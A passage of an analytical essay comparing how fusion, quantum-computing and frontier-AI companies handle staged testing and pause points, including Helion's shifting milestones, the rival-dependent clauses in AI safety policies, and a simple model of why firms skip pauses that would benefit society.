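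Subsystem tests are good at exposing faults in cooling or manufacturing, but they are less likely to expose rare errors that affect a whole logical qubit, such as the hourly bursts on Google's chips. Photonic qubits will have different faults from Google's, but PsiQuantum may first encounter some of them in a machine that fills a building. The company could then replace faulty cabinets one by one, but that would not fix a fault in the architecture.

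The large machine is also late, even though PsiQuantum skipped the intermediate computers and saved their cost. PsiQuantum (2024) announced A$940 million in equity, grants and loans from the Australian and Queensland governments for a site near Brisbane Airport that would be operational by the end of 2027. The Next Web's *PsiQuantum breaks ground in Australia* reports that construction began in 2026, at Moreton Bay, and that the company has given no date for the full system. A test laboratory for its chips and subsystems opened at nearby Griffith University only in May 2026.

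### Commonwealth Fusion Systems' smaller machines

Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants to build a power plant without first building a tokamak as large as ITER. According to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for 'Holy Grail' of Clean Energy*, the company uses high-temperature superconducting magnets, which it developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to make tokamaks smaller and cheaper.

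The formulas behind ITER show why this could work. If two tokamaks have the same shape, plasma temperature and ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, but the second has twice the magnetic field, its plasma can be four times as dense and produce 16 times the fusion power per cubic metre. The second tokamak can then match the first's total power with a sixteenth of the volume and 40% of the radius.

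| Quantity | Second machine relative to the first |
|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 2 |
| Radius | 0.40 |
| Plasma current | 0.79 |
| Density | 4 |
| Energy confinement time, by ITER's formula | 0.26 |
| Triple product | about 1 |
| Heat per square metre of wall | 6.3 |
| Magnetic pressure on the coils | 4 |

The higher density makes up for the shorter confinement time, so the small plasma comes as close to keeping itself hot as the large one. A compact machine avoids some problems of size but makes developers face others sooner. As the last two rows show, the same heat leaves through less than a sixth of the wall area, and the coils have to withstand four times the pressure.

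CFS also builds on an earlier machine. Graziano (2026), in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, traces the company's route back to a record experiment on MIT's Alcator C-Mod in September 2016. The next step is SPARC, a demonstration tokamak that should produce more energy from fusion than it takes to heat the plasma. A power plant called ARC would follow. This route has fewer stages than a programme that passes through ITER, but it still includes a test machine before the commercial one.

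SPARC was about 70% complete in January 2026, according to CFS's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, in the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026). He said CFS would switch it on in 2027. The trade magazine POWER reports that it was about 80% complete by the end of July, and that chief executive Bob Mumgaard had no new completion date to announce. At that pace, the remaining 20% would take until the second half of 2027, though assembly seldom proceeds evenly.

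### Selling the next machine before the last has reported

By then, Paluska said, Google had already committed to buy half of ARC's output, and the Italian energy company Eni had committed to buy some. CFS plans a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia for the early 2030s.

An early sale helps a company raise money and shows investors that someone wants the product. But a promise of 400 megawatts makes a disappointing result harder to act on. If SPARC's confinement time turned out 20% shorter than expected, engineers might want to enlarge ARC or build another test machine, and either choice would upset customers and lenders.

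Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers "validating the physics" of ARC in June 2026, before SPARC had produced a plasma. The papers can show that ARC's design agrees with theory and with results from existing tokamaks, but they cannot include the evidence that SPARC was built to provide. CFS has still left several years between the planned starts of SPARC and ARC, which is enough time to change the plant if SPARC's results show that it needs changing.

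Helion has left itself much less time between stages. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other, compress them with magnets, and recover electricity directly as the hot plasma expands and pushes back on the magnetic field. The company is building Orion, a 50-megawatt plant for Microsoft, while it is still testing Polaris, its seventh prototype.

| | Helion | Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
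|---|---|---|
| Test machine | Polaris, running | SPARC, about 80% complete in July 2026 |
| Main result still missing | Published evidence of net electricity | Any plasma |
| Power plant | Orion, 50 megawatts | ARC, 400 megawatts |
| Buyers | Microsoft | Google and Eni |
| Planned start | 2028 | Early 2030s |

Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, defends this overlap in Blum (2026), *Sam Altman's fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*, saying that the company built seven generations of machines faster than anyone else in fusion by developing several projects in parallel. OpenAI's Sam Altman, a major investor who was then Helion's chairman, regularly asked him how to go faster still. The overlap was only partial, because in February 2026 Helion had not begun to assemble Orion's fusion machine and could still use results from Polaris in its design. KPQ's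 *Helion Achieves Fusion Energy Milestone in Malaga* reports that Helion later received its state radiation licences and could start on the building for the generator.

Helion can change its plant's design more easily than its deadline. The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* reports that Helion must pay Microsoft penalties if it misses the deadline. "Right now, we're on track for it," Kirtley says in the article, "but I worry about it." The deadline has already affected what goes into the plant. US government funding of up to $175 million will help Helion develop better power electronics, which Kirtley says could double a plant's output, but *Helion получила $175 млн на полупроводники* (2026) reports that the work will finish too late for Orion.

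Several physicists doubt that the design will work. John Slough, a co-founder who has since split with Helion, told Scientific American that firing the plasmas together so fast will make them unstable and destroy the magnetic structure that holds them. Karl Lackner's group at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics argues that collisions will cool the ions towards the temperature of the electrons, so the machine will need much more energy than Helion assumes. Kirtley replies that each pulse is fast enough to end before the instabilities can grow or the ions lose too much heat.

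Polaris could settle much of this dispute, but Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data on how its plasmas perform, so outsiders cannot tell whether results from the previous stage justify building Orion. Microsoft, the customer, has little at stake either way. It told The Spokesman-Review that it has contracted for 40 gigawatts of clean energy, and Orion's 50 megawatts would add only about 0.1%. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate sustainability claims at the University of Michigan, calls the deal a clever form of greenwashing because Microsoft gets credit for a commitment that critics think Helion will obviously miss.

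### Milestones that are easy to announce

Companies that need to raise money also have reason to choose milestones that make good news. Helion (2026) announced in February that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees Celsius, a record for a privately developed fusion machine. Fusion needs high temperatures, but they are weak evidence of progress towards a power plant, because density and confinement matter as much. TFTR reached 510 million degrees in 1995, according to Bell, but its fusion power never exceeded about a quarter of its heating power.

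A company can also redefine a milestone. Helion originally said Polaris would demonstrate net electricity, meaning more electricity than the machine consumes, as early as 2024. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the goal is now to demonstrate "electricity from fusion". Helion said on its website that the term net electricity was poorly defined and caused confusion.

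The two goals are very different for a machine that works by recovering its own energy. Suppose each pulse starts with 100 units of electrical energy and fusion adds *F* units. If the machine recovers a share *η* of the total, its net output is

*η*(100 + *F*) − 100

| Share recovered | Fusion energy needed to break even | Net output if fusion adds 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 11.1 | −1.0 |
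| 85% | 17.6 | −6.5 |

In all three cases some of the recovered electricity comes from fusion, so Helion could claim to have met its new goal, but the machine produces more than it uses only in the first. Whether the plant works depends on a few percentage points of efficiency, which is also why better electronics could double its output. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* says that Polaris will also test different fuels and give the company confidence that it can build a commercial machine. A net gain would be much stronger grounds for that confidence than recovering some electricity from fusion.

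Helion has loosened its goal for Orion too. According to Neuhauser, it removed from its website a statement that the plant would produce electricity by 2028, and now says it will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining that phrase. Jackie Siebens, its public affairs director, told a conference that the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028, but that "in no universe" will it reach its full 50 megawatts that year. Helion may therefore be able to meet its deadline with a plant that supplies little or no power. Investors do not seem to have been deterred. A week after Neuhauser's article, Helion added $35 million to a funding round that had begun in June, as Stiffler (2026) reports in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*.

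A milestone can serve both publicity and engineering if someone else measures it and the next one is harder. In October 2026 General Fusion (2026), a Canadian company, reported an electron temperature of 1.1 keV, or about 12.6 million degrees, in its LM26 machine. That is far below Helion's figure, but the company used a standard laser method to measure it and wrote the paper with Britain's national fusion laboratory. It had also already named its next targets, which are 10 keV and then the combination of temperature, density and confinement needed for net energy. General Fusion is publicly traded and has as much reason as Helion to want headlines, but publishing its targets in advance makes it harder to substitute an easier one without anyone noticing.

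### Conditions that depend on rivals

AI companies compete for customers much more directly than fusion companies, and two of them have made their safety conditions depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, subject to four conditions:

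- It must rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's.

The clause is partly reasonable, because strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from another model that is unprotected. The requirement to announce the change is also valuable, because it lets outsiders object.

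The third condition applies to one company at a time, so five developers could each relax their safeguards by an amount that seems too small to matter and together raise the risk considerably. The fourth condition does not prevent this, since it compares OpenAI only with the competitor that released the unprotected system. If that competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could be very modest and still be stronger.

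Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell short of what a model required, regardless of what other developers did. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models.

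That argument is persuasive, but the new policy removes the pause point when commercial pressure is greatest. A developer with a long lead can stop without falling behind. Epoch AI found that the lead changes hands about every seven weeks, so few developers will have a lead they consider significant. Anthropic might not have been willing to keep its old pledge, so the new policy may be more honest, but it gives competitors less reason to believe that Anthropic will stop if they do.

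### TFTR's public sponsor

Public funding also creates pressure. In 1994 the Princeton team had promised the US Department of Energy 10 megawatts of fusion power from TFTR. According to Bell's account, the machine was due to close at the end of the 1994 budget year under the 1991 plan for the tritium experiments, and the laboratory was about to negotiate an extension with the department.

The team invited department officials to watch the attempt on 27 May, which ended in the disruption at 9.3 megawatts. The operators could have repaired the failed beam source first. They had run hundreds of plasmas at lower power without a disruption. Bell says the "lure of peak fusion performance" drew them towards the limit.

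The invitation does not prove that the officials' presence caused the disruption, since the team also wanted more helium nuclei to study. The same laboratory had resisted pressure from an audience before. On the first day of full tritium operation in December 1993, Dale Meade kept journalists waiting while the team repaired a neutron detector that would make their measurement of the result they were about to announce more reliable.

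By the time TFTR passed 10 megawatts in November 1994, the laboratory had secured funding for another year. But budget cuts for 1996 ended both TFTR and its planned successor, and TFTR ran for the last time in April 1997.

### Why a firm may not pause when society would want it to

A simple model shows how a well-informed company can rationally skip a pause that would benefit everyone else. Let *p* be the probability that continuing will cause a serious accident, *L* the total loss if it does, and *c* the cost of the delay. Assume that a pause would prevent the accident. Society gains from the pause if *pL* is greater than *c*. The company bears only a share *s* of the loss, so it gains only if

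*s* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability is 1%, the loss would be $200 billion, the company would bear 10% of it, and the delay would cost $0.8 billion.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | $2.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Net result of pausing | gain of $1.2 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

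The company would pause only if the probability of an accident were above 4%, although a pause is worthwhile for society at any probability above 0.4%. Better measurements alone would not close this gap, because a company that knew the probability was exactly 2% would still continue.

Competition widens the gap. Suppose $0.5 billion of the cost of delay is business that would go to competitors. Society does not lose that money, so the pause costs society only $0.3 billion and yields a net gain of $1.7 billion. If all the competitors paused together, the company's cost would also fall to $0.3 billion, still more than the $0.2 billion it would save by pausing. If the law also made it bear 20% of the loss, it would save $0.4 billion and choose to pause. That liability would not be enough without the joint pause, because pausing alone would cost the company $0.8 billion.

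The model can also justify a company's refusal to stop. If there is a 50% chance that a competitor would cause the same accident anyway, a pause by one company avoids only half the expected loss. With the original figures, society's gain falls from $1.2 billion to $0.2 billion. This calculation puts numbers on Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge. If the delay also held back medical or economic benefits worth more than $2 billion, society would be better off without the pause.

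The share *s* explains why skipping a stage matters less in fusion and quantum computing. If Orion never works, most of the loss falls on Helion and the investors who chose to take the risk. Governments have taken on some of the risk too. The US Commerce Department's letters of intent offer up to $175 million to Helion and $85 million to CFS, according to OKdiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*, and PsiQuantum has signed one for $100 million. These sums are small compared with the losses an AI accident could cause for people who never agreed to the risk.

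### The pauses and proposals of 2026

AI companies stopped repeatedly in 2026, although the model seems to predict that they will not. OpenAI halted RL training twice, delayed its largest training run and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments. OpenAI slowed down in August without waiting for its competitors to do the same, and said in a public statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

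These decisions are evidence that competition does not make every pause impossible, but they do not show that the incentives are sound. Most of the stops followed incidents, which made a worse accident seem more likely and raised the share of the loss that OpenAI could expect to bear. In late September, according to thezvi, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. The halts were also short, lasting two weeks and 11 days. Sam Altman said that GPT-6.1 Astra would not have been good for users, and a company has ordinary commercial reasons to hold back such a product. A harder test would be a long pause by a company that has had no incident and whose customers want its model.

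Calls for a slower pace, including a letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier", also became more prominent. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers admit outside evaluators, companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself only to admitting outside evaluators, that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei.

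The step that companies were willing to take by themselves was the one that costs them least, because evaluators can work while training continues. Coordinating the pace would affect *c*, the cost of delay, but nearly every strong competitor would have to take part, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was not persuaded. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay is further evidence that companies sometimes stop voluntarily. But a company that decides for itself when to stop can still win customers from those that have agreed to wait.

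Zvi Mowshowitz suggested coordinating less formally. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, he wanted Anthropic to reciprocate by releasing no new top-level model until about the end of the year, unless someone caught up. Anthropic had the strongest model at the time, so it would have lost relatively little by waiting. He advised the company not to announce the pause, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law. But OpenAI could not have distinguished an unannounced pause from an ordinary gap between releases.

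### Who controls the pause point

The proposed remedies differ mainly in who can prevent the next step.

| Who decides or checks | Example | Power to stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | France's nuclear regulator for ITER | Strong, for the dangers that the law covers |
| Independent technical reviewers | Evaluators in DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative | None, unless money or a licence depends on their findings |
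| Funder that pays by milestone | DARPA, which can refuse a company the next award | Moderate, since the company may find money elsewhere |
| Auditors | Audits under Illinois law | Indirect, through exposure and legal consequences |
| The company itself | The voluntary White House accord | Complete, but the company can choose not to use it |

A regulator takes the decision away from the company altogether. ITER's managers cannot start the second D-T phase just because they judge that a delay would be too expensive. But a regulator controls only the risks it is responsible for. Washington State's health department licensed Orion on the basis of its radioactive materials and emissions, and had no reason to ask whether Polaris had produced net electricity. This division makes sense when only investors would suffer from a technical failure. An AI regulator would need to understand the technical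 question itself, because a model's safety depends on whether it behaves as intended.

Independent reviewers can supply that understanding. They improve the estimate of *p*, and publishing their findings can embarrass a company that ignores them. But the company in the example above already knew the probability and carried on, so reviewers also need access to someone with the authority to stop it.

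Helion's contract with Microsoft penalises it for missing a date, which makes it more expensive to stop and fix a problem. A funder can instead pay by milestone, when a company has produced specified evidence, however long that takes. The funder has to define the evidence carefully and refuse substitutes, or a company could be paid for generating any electricity from fusion when the funder wanted net electricity. It also helps if the funder does not profit from speed. Under the US plan, the Commerce Department would receive a $175 million stake in Helion without voting rights, so the government would gain from a higher share price but could not vote to delay a premature step.

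Auditors compare what a company did with a written standard, so an audit can be no stricter than that standard. Illinois has brought outside auditors into AI law, and they could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But if the company has dropped an unconditional promise to pause from its policy, an auditor who checks only compliance with that policy can't hold the company to that promise. Audits would be more useful if lawmakers also required every developer's policy to contain certain conditions.

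The White House accord leaves control with the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its advantage over Amodei's proposal is that Meta has joined. But it is voluntary and has no legal force, and a company that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation.

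Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common standards could make several companies stop at the same point, so that each would lose less ground by delaying, but the companies would again be agreeing among themselves. Mowshowitz notes that the antitrust problem disappears when companies act in response to a law or a lawsuit. OpenAI answered Florida's motion by offering to work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A legal pause point that applied to every developer would let OpenAI stop without losing its customers to a competitor.
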